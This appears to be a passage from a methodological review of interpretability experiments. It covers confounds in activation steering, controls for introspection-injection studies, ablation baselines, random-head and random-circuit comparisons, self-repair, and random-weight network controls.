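A random direction is nearly perpendicular to both the concept direction *s* and the confound direction *c*, so the vector could beat it even if only *c* affected the output. Shuffling the labels doesn't separate the two, because each flipped label reverses *s* and *c* together. Neither does testing on new questions in the same format, because *c* works just as well on them. Telling them apart requires a test in which the concept and the confound predict different answers.

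### Reassigning the answer letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef.

1. They built CAA directions from prompts that listed the options as A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. Each direction pointed from one label (the source) to another (the target), and came from the last token before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the network.
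2. They froze the directions, layers and strength.
3. They tested held-out situations under all six ways of assigning the labels to the letters.
4. They measured how far steering raised the target's score relative to the source's, and subtracted the average effect of five random vectors of equal length.

Each run received two scores. The extraction-index effect uses the letters that the target and source had when the direction was built, and the semantic-label effect uses the letters they have in the test. For example, a direction from taboo (the source) to expected (the target) might be built with taboo as A and expected as C, then tested with expected as A, taboo as B and normal as C. If the direction carries the concept, it should raise A relative to B. If it carries the letters, it should raise C relative to A.

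| Labels for A / B / C | Extraction-index effect | Semantic-label effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The effects are changes in log probability ratios, so 3.00 means that steering multiplied the probability of the old target letter relative to the old source letter by about 20. In the same runs, the semantic-label effect was −0.33, so the model moved slightly away from the intended label. A random-direction control would not have revealed this, because the original effect of 4.63 was calculated after subtracting the random vectors' effect.

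We can estimate how much of the 4.63 came from letters and how much from meaning if we assume that each part raises its target, lowers its source by the same amount, and leaves the third option unchanged. The last three rows of the table each swap two labels. Averaged over those rows, the letter part cancels out of the semantic-label effect, leaving 0.92 for meaning, and the meaning part cancels out of the extraction-index effect, leaving 3.63 for letters. These add up to 4.55, close to the measured 4.63, so letters account for roughly four fifths of the effect.

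The original letters also had fixed positions in the list, so Gao and colleagues varied the row order and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. The identifier mattered more than the row in all four models. In Mistral, the extraction-index effect fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with digits. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception to the main result, because its semantic-label effect (2.20) was larger than its extraction-index effect (1.55).

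A model that could not follow the new answer key would also seem to favour the old letters. Without steering, the models classified only 47% to 51% of situations correctly on average, compared with 33% for guessing. But the extraction-index effect remained larger when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model got right under all six mappings.

They then looked for the part of the steering direction responsible for the effect. For a set of training prompts, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' logits, which is the direction that raises one letter over the other fastest. A subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, captured more than 90% of these gradients. The part of the steering direction inside this subspace had 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of the extraction-index effect, while the rest kept 1.0%.

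With the letter part removed, the vector still had little semantic-label effect, so the removal did not uncover a strong concept vector. Building the direction from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, gave a similar result. The extraction-index effect fell by 98.3%, and the already small semantic-label effect also fell.

Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result. The semantic-label effect was positive under all five reassignments and larger than the extraction-index effect in each. However, three of the four models were steered at about half depth instead of three quarters. The semantic-label effect was also larger at half depth on NormBank, so the choice of layer may explain much of the reversal. The fourth model, Qwen, had also shown a larger semantic-label effect on NormBank. On MNLI, a dataset about whether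 one sentence follows from another, the researchers used the original layers, and the letters again had the larger effect overall, though not in Qwen.

Researchers can reduce this confound by building the direction under each of the six mappings and averaging the results, so that each label is paired with each letter equally often. On NormBank, this cut the gain under the original mapping from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised the gain from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model answered with the label itself, such as "taboo". Mistral still slightly favoured the original letters.

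Answering in words also has a confound, because a higher score for "taboo" may show only that steering made the word more likely, without affecting how the model judges the situation. A direction built from prompts that contained only a label, with no scenario, raised the target word by 2.62, almost as much as the original CAA direction did.

### Swapping who is right

A vector meant to reduce sycophancy might make a model more truthful, or it might make the model contradict the user. If the user is wrong in every test question, both would raise the score. Testing the same fact with a user who is right separates them. If steering pushes the score by *t* towards the truth and by *o* towards opposing the user, the two effects are

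$$\Delta_{\text{wrong user}} = t + o, \qquad \Delta_{\text{correct user}} = t - o$$

Luo and colleagues, who compared a sycophancy vector with three null families, ran this test on 64 facts from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. They used frozen vectors for Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model on both complete answer choices and continuations of the text, giving four combinations of model and score.

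Steering raised the correct answer's score in all four cases when the user was wrong. When the user was right, it lowered that score by more than the allowed 0.10 in three of them, as we would expect if steering mainly made the model disagree. The exception was Qwen when scored on answer choices, but steering did not make it choose the right answer more often when the user was wrong. It chose correctly on 51 of the 64 facts before steering and 50 afterwards.

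The researchers also tested steering on 1,024 new claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, balancing answer position and prompt wording. In Qwen, the right answer's average margin over the wrong one rose by 0.37 with the vector and fell by 0.90 with its reverse. In DeepSeek, the vector failed both the margin and accuracy tests, and in Gemma-3-27B it lowered the margin by 0.13 instead of raising it. Accuracy did not reliably improve in any model. The average margin can rise without improving accuracy because an answer changes only when its own margin crosses zero.

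### Control questions in introspection experiments

Studies of whether models can introspect, or report on their own internal states, face a similar problem. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations. He then steered them with the vector for a word such as "dust" and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and steering strength, Claude Opus 4.1 answered yes and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It never answered yes in 100 trials without an injection.

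Those 100 trials rule out a model that always says yes, but steering might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in yes answers.

Other researchers ran similar controls on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two very large models with 821 concepts. It used 20 plain questions, and also absurd questions in the same format as the injection question, including its statement that half of the trials were controls. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected a concept during an earlier turn of the conversation and removed it before asking. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) compared the two kinds of question at 40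 combinations of layer and strength in a much smaller model.

| Study and model | Effect on the injection question | Control question | Effect on the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Detects and names the concept in about 20% of trials | Unrelated questions | No increase in "yes" |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | "Yes" in 53.9% of coherent answers at layer 30 | Plain questions | "Yes" below 3% for 17 of 20 |
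| | | Does it have hands it can feel? | "Yes" in 29% at layer 30 |
| | | Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow? | "Yes" in 16.3% at layer 30 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Probability of "yes" rises from 0.8% to 39.9% | Clear factual questions | Changes by less than 0.2 points |
| | | Questions with no clear answer | Changes by up to 8.0 points |
| | | Common misconceptions | Changes by up to 25.8 points |
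| Hahami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | "Yes" gains over "no" | Clear factual questions | The same gain (r = 0.999) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain on the injection question was on average 0.006 logits smaller than the gain on the factual questions, so the yes answers were not evidence of introspection. In the larger models, the effect was larger on the injection question in the best settings, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the control.

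Factual questions can be too easy a control. Adding 4.4 logits raises a 0.8% probability of "yes" to about 40%, but raises a 0.001% probability to only 0.08%. A strong general push towards "yes" would therefore be almost invisible on a question such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This may be why Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw much larger shifts on misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several prompt conditions, these shifts exceeded the one on the injection question. Comparing logits, as Hahami and colleagues did, avoids the problem. Lederman and Mahowald also checked the ratio of "yes" to "no" inside their models and found that steering mostly lowered it on plain questions, which is better evidence against a general bias than the low percentages alone.

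Questions in the same format as the real one are a stricter control, but they can differ from it in unintended ways. Lederman and Mahowald showed the steered model a conversation with another model and asked whether the other model had received an injection. At many layers, the steered model answered yes about as often as when asked about itself. At some early layers, it answered yes much less often about the other model, and in an earlier version of the paper they interpreted this gap as evidence of direct access to internal states. They withdrew that interpretation after finding that the prompt about the other model was also longer. A similarly long prompt about the model itself also produced few yes answers.

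Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Because this isn't a yes-or-no question, a general preference for "yes" cannot raise accuracy, and rotating the injection through all five positions cancels any preference for a position. At the best layer and strength, Llama 8B chose the correct sentence about 88% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Performance depended strongly on the setting, though. In a version with ten sentences, accuracy averaged 16.8% across all layers and strengths, compared with 10% by chance.

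A model could still pass by reacting to anything unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* with a prompt that told the model it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an injected thought when the only options were an injection or nothing. When Singh and colleagues added "manipulated text" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The yes answers in the original design may therefore show only that the models detected something unusual, not that they were aware of injected thoughts.

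### Reversing the vector and trying other concepts

In the sycophancy audit, steering with both *v* and −*v* helped rule out general disturbance. But if *v* is the sum of a concept component *s* and a confound *c*, −*v* reverses both, so this test cannot separate them.

Gao and colleagues also tested a method based on Inference-Time Intervention, which steers a chosen set of attention heads. With the original answer letters, the real vectors beat their sign-reversed versions by 14.13 in three models. But when they reassigned the letters, the extraction-index effect exceeded the semantic-label effect under every mapping, by 5.63 to 9.33. A vector can therefore pass a sign-reversal test by a wide margin while mostly carrying information about answer letters.

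In the introspection experiments, however, Lindsey found that at a suitable strength, reversed concept vectors prompted reports of an injected thought about as often as the originals. Random vectors did so in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength. The words the model claimed to notice had no discernible pattern with either reversed or random vectors. Detection in this experiment therefore did not require the vector to represent the concept it was built from.

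Another control is a vector for an unrelated concept, built in the same way. For example, a researcher could steer with a corrigibility vector and measure sycophancy. If both sets of pairs use the same answer format, the vectors are roughly *s*₁ + *c* and *s*₂ + *c*, so an effect of the shared *c* should appear with both. A random vector contains no *c*, so it cannot reveal this effect. The control fails if the confound occurs in only one set, for example if only the sycophancy answers begin with "Yes".

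Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came close to this design by injecting nine concepts, one at a time, and asking the model to pick the injected one from a shuffled list. Each concept's vector serves as a control for the other eight. They read the model's choices from a layer near the end of the network. With the best of 24 prompts, the model picked "programming" 99.9% of the time when it was injected and "death" 89% of the time, but it never picked "cats" or "bread" when those were injected. A general disturbance could not produce this pattern, so the vectors did carry information about particular concepts. They accept that this information may have persisted in the model's activations without the model detecting it as an injection.

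In 4,733 cases, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought but named the wrong concept, and 74.8% of those wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model could detect an injection without identifying the injected concept.

### Scoring what the model writes

Scoring free-form answers tests whether steering changes what a model writes, and multiple-choice scores may not predict this. Gao and colleagues applied published CAA vectors to two Llama 2 Chat models and had three language models rate the free-form answers from 0 to 10.

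| Behaviour | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in free-text rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.3 | +1.60 (0.84 to 2.44) |
| Refusal | +3.3 | −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18) |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | +1.11 (0.57 to 1.75) |

The refusal vector strongly shifted the models toward the refusing option in multiple-choice questions but did not make them refuse more in free text. The multiple-choice effect was about as large after the researchers swapped A and B, so a preference for one letter does not explain it. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in free text. The free-text tests used twice the steering strength, which might explain the sycophancy result but makes the lack of extra refusals more surprising.

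The averages also hide differences between the models. The hallucination rating rose by 2.72 in the 13-billion-parameter model and by only 0.29 in the smaller one, where the interval included zero.

Luo and colleagues had three people rate free-form answers to their mirrored prompts. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of DeepSeek's answers that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points, with a one-sided 99% lower bound of 5 points. When the user was right, the share rose by 3 points, and the lower bound stayed within the allowed loss of 10 points. DeepSeek passed both tests, although it had failed the mirrored test on both of its model-based scores. Qwen had passed the mirrored test on one of those scores, but in the human ratings it gained only 2 points when the user was wrong, with a lower bound of −9.

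Whether an automatic judge can replace human raters depends on the task. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the judges' ratings correlated at 0.93 with human ratings on 180 answers. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the judge, Gemma-3-27B, had a macro-F1 of 0.56, below the 0.80 the researchers had required. Macro-F1 measures accuracy with equal weight on rare and common categories. This matters because about 83% of the answers stated the correct fact, so a judge could agree with people on most answers and still miss many of the false ones.

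The judge's failure also limits what we can conclude from DeepSeek's success, because the full comparison with null vectors relied on the judge, and the human raters scored only a sample of the answers produced with those vectors. The vector made DeepSeek correct mistaken users more often, but the experiment does not establish that random vectors would have had a smaller effect.

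## What should a patched component be compared with?

Every patching score includes a comparison with the corrupted run, so it depends on how the researcher corrupted the prompt. Removing a component also involves a comparison, because something must replace its output. Both the corruption and the replacement affect the result, even before the researcher adds an outside control such as random heads, a different source prompt or a random circuit.

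### What replaces the original activation

| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise to the input vectors of the key tokens | The model never met such inputs in training |
| Token replacement | Swaps the key tokens for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum" | Reveals only what differs between the two prompts |
| Zero ablation | Sets the component's output to zero | Zero may be far from any output the component normally produces |
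| Mean ablation | Uses the component's average output over a set of prompts | The result depends on the set, and the average may not resemble any real output |
| Resample ablation | Uses the component's output on another prompt | The result depends on the other prompt |

Gaussian noise and token replacement change the prompt, while the three kinds of ablation change a component's output directly. Researchers don't always use these names the same way. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), resample ablation means using the output from one corrupted prompt. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, it means averaging over several corrupted versions of each equation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) warns that papers often don't explicitly state the replacement value and the set of reference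 prompts, although both can change the outcome.

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared Gaussian noise with token replacement and found that the peak effect on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher with noise. But token replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise damages the model's normal workings. In the task with the two names, name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. Token replacement kept this pattern, with the names' roles swapped, but noise made the heads split their attention between the names, at 26% and 21%. When they restored the heads that largely determine what the name movers copy, the patching score was 1.04 with token replacement but only 0.49 with noise. A component can therefore seem unimportant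 because the noise has disrupted the later heads that would have used its output.

The choice of which token to corrupt also matters. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every method found all three when they corrupted the first mention of both names. Both results are valid because the two corruptions remove different information.

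Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement because it keeps the model on familiar kinds of input. Later work shows that familiar values do not settle the matter, because the size of the change can still vary from prompt to prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If a researcher sets such a neuron to the value *v*, the dose is

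$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where *m* is the midpoint of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the neuron past its value for the false one. On the false statement the dose is +2, so the supposed removal doubles the neuron's signal.

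Mean ablation has a similar problem when the two activations are close together. If the activations are 2.6 and 2.4 and the average over all statements is 2, the dose on the first statement is −5. Mean ablation is roughly neutral when averaged over many balanced pairs, but individual pairs can receive very large doses. Applying the same procedure to every pair therefore does not disturb them all equally, just as steering vectors of equal length do not.

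### Changing the donor prompt

The donor is the prompt that supplies the patched activation. A donor unrelated to the task tests whether any foreign activation would have the same effect. This is a good check for damage but a weak test of what information the component carries, because an unrelated prompt would rarely supply the right answer. A stricter donor is the original prompt with one thing changed.

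Wessel used two such donors in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. The model sees three-token patterns that follow a rule, such as ABA, where the last token repeats the first, or ABB, where it repeats the second. It then has to complete a new pattern. An earlier study identified a circuit with three stages: abstraction heads turn tokens into variables, induction heads work out the pattern, and retrieval heads recover the answer token. Wessel copied these heads' activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. A prompt without examples has nowhere to patch the abstraction heads, so in that case the patched circuit includes only the other two stages.

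The table gives percent accuracy on the ABA rule. The matched donor ends with the same tokens as the target prompt, and the shuffled-token donor follows the same rule with different tokens.

| Model and target prompt | No patch | Whole circuit, matched donor | Random heads | Induction heads, matched donor | Induction heads, shuffled-token donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, one example | 16.5 | 87.5 | 9.0 | 70.5 | 54.0 |
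| Gemma 2-2B, no examples | 1.0 | 56.0 | 0.5 | 31.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, one example | 59.5 | 94.5 | 66.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, no examples | 2.5 | 72.0 | 5.0 | 35.5 | 38.5 |

With one example, patching random heads lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in Gemma and raised it by 7 points in Llama. In Llama, the circuit's gain is therefore 35 points over no patch but 28 over random heads. The gain is large against either baseline, so the effect of patching random heads does not explain it.

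The shuffled-token donor shows how much of the effect depends on particular tokens. It follows the same rule as the matched donor, so it cannot show what happens when the rule is absent. In Llama, the two donors worked about equally well, which suggests that the induction heads carry the rule in an abstract form. Under Wessel's requirement that the real patch beat both controls, this tie would count as a failure. Wessel instead interprets the tie as evidence of abstraction, which makes more sense.

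Changing the donor's rule while keeping the final tokens the same is a better test of whether the heads carry the rule. Wessel did this for prompts without examples. The model tended to complete the same pattern A, B with A when the donor followed ABA and with B when it followed ABB. General damage would not make the answer follow the donor's rule.

However, the shuffled-token results cover only the induction heads. Retrieval heads from a matched donor may carry the answer token, and patching them alone raised Gemma's one-example accuracy from 16.5% to 67%. Patching the whole circuit raised it to 87.5%. Wessel argues that copying the answer would have raised it to 99%, the accuracy Gemma reaches with ten examples. But copying could also be incomplete, so we can't tell from the shortfall how much of the gain came from the rule.

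### Random heads and the layers they come from

The simplest random-head control matches only the number of heads. It is often too easy to beat, because heads in different layers can have very different effects. Matching the number of heads in each layer controls for this. Matching heads by how much they attend to the relevant tokens is stricter still.

Researchers also have to decide whether the random sets may include heads from the proposed circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for the two names has 26 of the 144 heads, so a random set of three heads includes at least one of them about 45% of the time. If researchers exclude the circuit's heads, the control is easier to beat, but they are then comparing the circuit with the rest of the model instead of with typical heads.

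Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied layer-matched controls to visual heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. Researchers commonly find such heads by ranking heads on how much they attend to the part of an image that a question refers to. Kadir and Sonntag ranked heads in twelve ways. Their questions asked either about a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel?") or for an object ("Find the truck"). They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the question's tokens, or the generated answer, using either comics or photographs. For each combination, they took the top 100 heads, about 9% of the model's total, and ran two tests on 400 new items.

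1. To test steering, they showed the model four photographs in a grid. They forced the heads to attend to the photograph with the right answer, then to one with a wrong answer. The score is the difference in the probability of the right answer.
2. To test necessity, they hid the image from the heads and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They subtracted the fall for an image that did not contain the answer.
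3. They repeated both tests on random sets of 100 heads with the same number in each layer as the real set. There were 20 random sets for each combination. For the two combinations that used object questions and attention from the question's tokens, they raised this to 250 in the necessity test.

| How the heads were found | Steering score | Mean for random heads | Steering p | Necessity score | Mean for random heads |
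|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object question, question tokens, comics | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.14 | 0.116 | 0.002 |
| Object question, question tokens, photographs | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| Position question, last token, comics | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.43 | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position question, last token, photographs | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.38 | −0.002 | 0.000 |

None of the twelve sets steered significantly better than its random sets, with p-values from 0.14 to 1. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so comparing a real set with only one of them gives a result that depends mostly on luck. The first set in the table beat 18 of its 20 random sets. A researcher who drew only one of those 20 would have had a 90% chance of concluding that the real heads steered better. Two earlier papers on visual heads each used a single random set.

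The steering result may apply only to very strong interventions. Kadir and Sonntag used the default strength from earlier work, which adds 10,000 to a head's attention scores for the chosen photograph and subtracts 10,000 for the rest of the image. The head then has almost no attention left for anything else, including the text of the question, which might explain why random heads had such large and erratic effects. In a small pilot with a strength of 3, three of the four sets tested steered better than all five of their random sets. The two object-question sets in the table scored 0.869 and 0.789, while random heads averaged −0.103 and 0.204. With five random sets the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, so the pilot does not establish specificity, but it does justify repeating the experiment at lower strengths.

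The result was much clearer in the necessity test, where the two object-question sets beat all 250 random sets, by 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations. Even so, their Holm-corrected p-value was 0.048, 12 times the lowest possible uncorrected value of 1/251. With thirteen combinations, the same result would have missed the 5% threshold.

Only these two sets passed after correction, but the other ten could not have passed, because with 20 random sets their p-values could not fall below 1/21. Five of the ten beat all 20 random sets. In a separate test on 120 image grids, Kadir and Sonntag hid one photograph at a time from the heads and drew 100 random sets for each combination. The eight sets found from question or answer tokens produced 25% to 53% of the largest possible effect, while the four found from the last token produced at most 1%. So more than two of the twelve sets are probably necessary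 to some degree.

The size of an effect matters as well as its rank. In that test, two of the last-token sets beat all 100 random sets with scores of only 0.004 and 0.001, because the random scores hardly varied.

Even after layer matching, the real heads paid three to six times as much attention to images as the random heads. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew further random sets from heads in the same layer with similar attention to images. All of the necessity effects persisted. The 100 heads that paid the most attention to images had a necessity score of −0.002, so attention to images does not by itself make heads necessary. Sets chosen to cause general damage, including one of 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025.

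Stable selection does not show specificity either, because a consistent ranking can measure something the model does not depend on. When Kadir and Sonntag split their head-selection data in half, 96 to 99 of the 100 selected heads were the same in both halves. This included the position-question sets found from the last token, which had no measurable effect on necessity. The choice of ranking mattered far more than the sample. A median of 84 heads remained when they changed the image collection, 55 when they changed the question, and 49 when they changed where they measured attention.

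Kadir and Sonntag extended the work to five more models but used only one random set per group of heads. One set is enough to support the necessity results in most of these models, because the random heads had small effects and the real heads had much larger ones. But with only one set, the steering results are as uncertain as the ones Kadir and Sonntag criticise.

### Random circuits of equal size

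A circuit claim also specifies the connections between components, so its control has to be a random circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits. Two were synthetic circuits built into a model by hand, where the right answer is known, and four came from trained transformers.

- The induction circuit continues repeated text, and comes from a toy model.
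- The Docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code, and also comes from a toy model.
- The circuit for the two names comes from GPT-2 small.
- The Greater-Than circuit, also from GPT-2 small, completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

Three strict tests compare a circuit with an ideal, and two more flexible ones compare it with random circuits.

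| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | Trained circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts | None |
| Independence | When removed, leave a model whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | Induction |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as a randomly added one | Induction, Docstring |
| Sufficiency | Reproduce the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits | All four, but against random circuits of different sizes |
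| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than at least 90% of random circuits of equal size | All four against circuits from the rest of the model; all but Docstring against circuits from the whole model |

Both synthetic circuits passed all three strict tests, so the tests are not impossible to pass. The circuit for the two names and the Greater-Than circuit failed all three, but even a small flaw is enough to fail two of the tests. A circuit that scored 0.01 logits below the full model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, and a single superfluous connection is enough to fail minimality. The minimality failures were substantial, though. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's connections and a fifth of those in the circuit for the two names with little effect on performance.

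A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data do not show a clear difference, so almost any circuit would pass a test with too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real failure.

The flexible tests used 100 random circuits at each size, built by joining random paths from the model's input to its output. Large random circuits are harder to beat, partly because they often contain the real circuit. Though imperfect, both GPT-2 small circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The induction and Docstring circuits, also imperfect, did better than random circuits with 30% of the connections.

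The removal results depended on what replaced the removed activations. With token replacement, corrupting the whole model did less damage on the two GPT-2 small tasks than corrupting the circuit alone, but this did not happen with zero ablation. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit may therefore come partly from the mismatch between its corrupted activations and the clean ones around them.

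Later studies suggest that beating random circuits of equal size is usually easy. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for circuits that track whether something is alive. At the size where each circuit first recovered 85% of the model's performance, it outscored random circuits by 86 to 94 percentage points. Most small random circuits don't work, so beating them rules out very little.

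A useless circuit can score above zero. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and so did the model with the proposed circuit removed. A score of 0.25 on those questions would therefore be close to the baseline.

Comparing a circuit with other plausible circuits is a harder test than comparing it with random ones. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated search methods 30 times per task and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. The circuit that best matched the full model's output was sometimes worse than the others on held-out prompts. Outperforming random circuits therefore shows that a circuit contains useful connections, but many other circuits might have done so too, as the interchangeable circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest.

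### When removing a component hides its contribution

Besides crediting a component with an effect that others would also have, researchers can wrongly dismiss a component because removing it changes little. This happens when other parts of the model make up for the loss, a process called self-repair.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small. The average logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57 because eight backup heads compensated. When they removed the backups as well, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone. Testing heads one at a time would therefore understate the importance of both groups.

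Self-repair also occurs outside this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found it when removing whole layers during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it when removing single heads on ordinary training text, in many of the later layers of several models. The repair was often incomplete and varied in size between heads, so researchers cannot correct for it by multiplying every removal effect by a fixed factor.

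Patching can reveal contributions that removal hides. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in its simplified model, the effects of patching and removal are determined by different quantities, and neither effect limits the other. A weak removal result therefore does not refute a strong patching result, as in the earlier case where either of two components is enough on its own.

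Gong and colleagues found the backups by measuring the effect of removing each remaining head, with and without the name movers present, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were absent. This ranking distinguished the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665.

Growth in a head's effect could also be a general response to damage, so Gong and colleagues needed a control that caused similar damage elsewhere. They searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in lost performance and in how far they shifted the model's output. Removing these groups instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the backup heads were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. When they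 removed the name movers but held the backup heads at their original outputs, performance fell sharply, which confirms that the backup heads had been compensating for the loss.

Researchers disagree about what the backups do when nothing is missing. Gong and colleagues describe a backup as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components are already active and push against the main signal. In their experiments, a component's contribution to the verdict changed with the dose λ along a straight line:

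$$E(\lambda)=a+\gamma\lambda$$

Here *a* is the contribution when the main signal is neutral, and a negative γ means that the component opposes the signal. If *a* is 0.5 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1.5 in the normal model and 0.5 after the signal is removed. A removal experiment would show the contribution rising by 2, as if the component had switched on, although its response to the signal never changed.

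Of the 81 downstream components that the main neurons could affect, 68 followed this pattern, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between. On the two-name task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. This is good evidence that some self-repair works this way. But the larger experiment covered only one task, and its components came from a group chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

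Self-repair can also make a comparison with random heads misleading, because the model may compensate for losing the real heads but not the random ones. In Gong and colleagues' control, the 16 random groups did about as much damage as the name movers, the heads that write the answer. Judged by the lost logit difference alone, the name movers would have looked no more necessary than those groups.

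## Can these methods find a mechanism where there is none?

An untrained-network control replaces the trained model itself, whereas a random vector or a random set of heads replaces only one part of the experiment. The researcher runs the whole procedure, including any search for the best layer, direction or circuit, on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This network has learned nothing, so it can't contain a learned mechanism for judging sentiment or keeping track of names. If the procedure appears to find one anyway, then finding one in the trained model is not evidence that training put it there.

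The idea is older than most work on patching. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. They randomised the classifier's weights and found that some maps still looked plausible. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a related control for probes, called a control task. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. The network never learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on parts of speech, its success on parts of speech is weak evidence about the network.

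### The dead salmon in a language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after the brain scans of a dead fish, argues that researchers should test every interpretability result against explicit alternatives of this kind. It opens with a demonstration on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. The analysis averages the model's activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some principal components of these averages correlate with whether the sentence is positive or negative (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicts this better than chance.

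These two results have different causes. The correlations come from testing many components at many layers without a correction, as with the salmon, and would probably not survive one, according to the paper. The probe succeeds because a random network still gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different vectors. The average activation therefore depends on which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn which words go with praise. This signal is real, and testing on new sentences would confirm it, but it does not show that the network computes sentiment.

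A stricter test in the paper's appendix compares each trained network with 20 random ones. Each random network goes through the same probing procedure, and a trained layer passes at the 5% level only if its probe outperforms the probes from all 20.

- For sentiment in BERT, with 1,000 sentences, every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none passed against the random networks.
- For parts of speech in BERT, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers passed.
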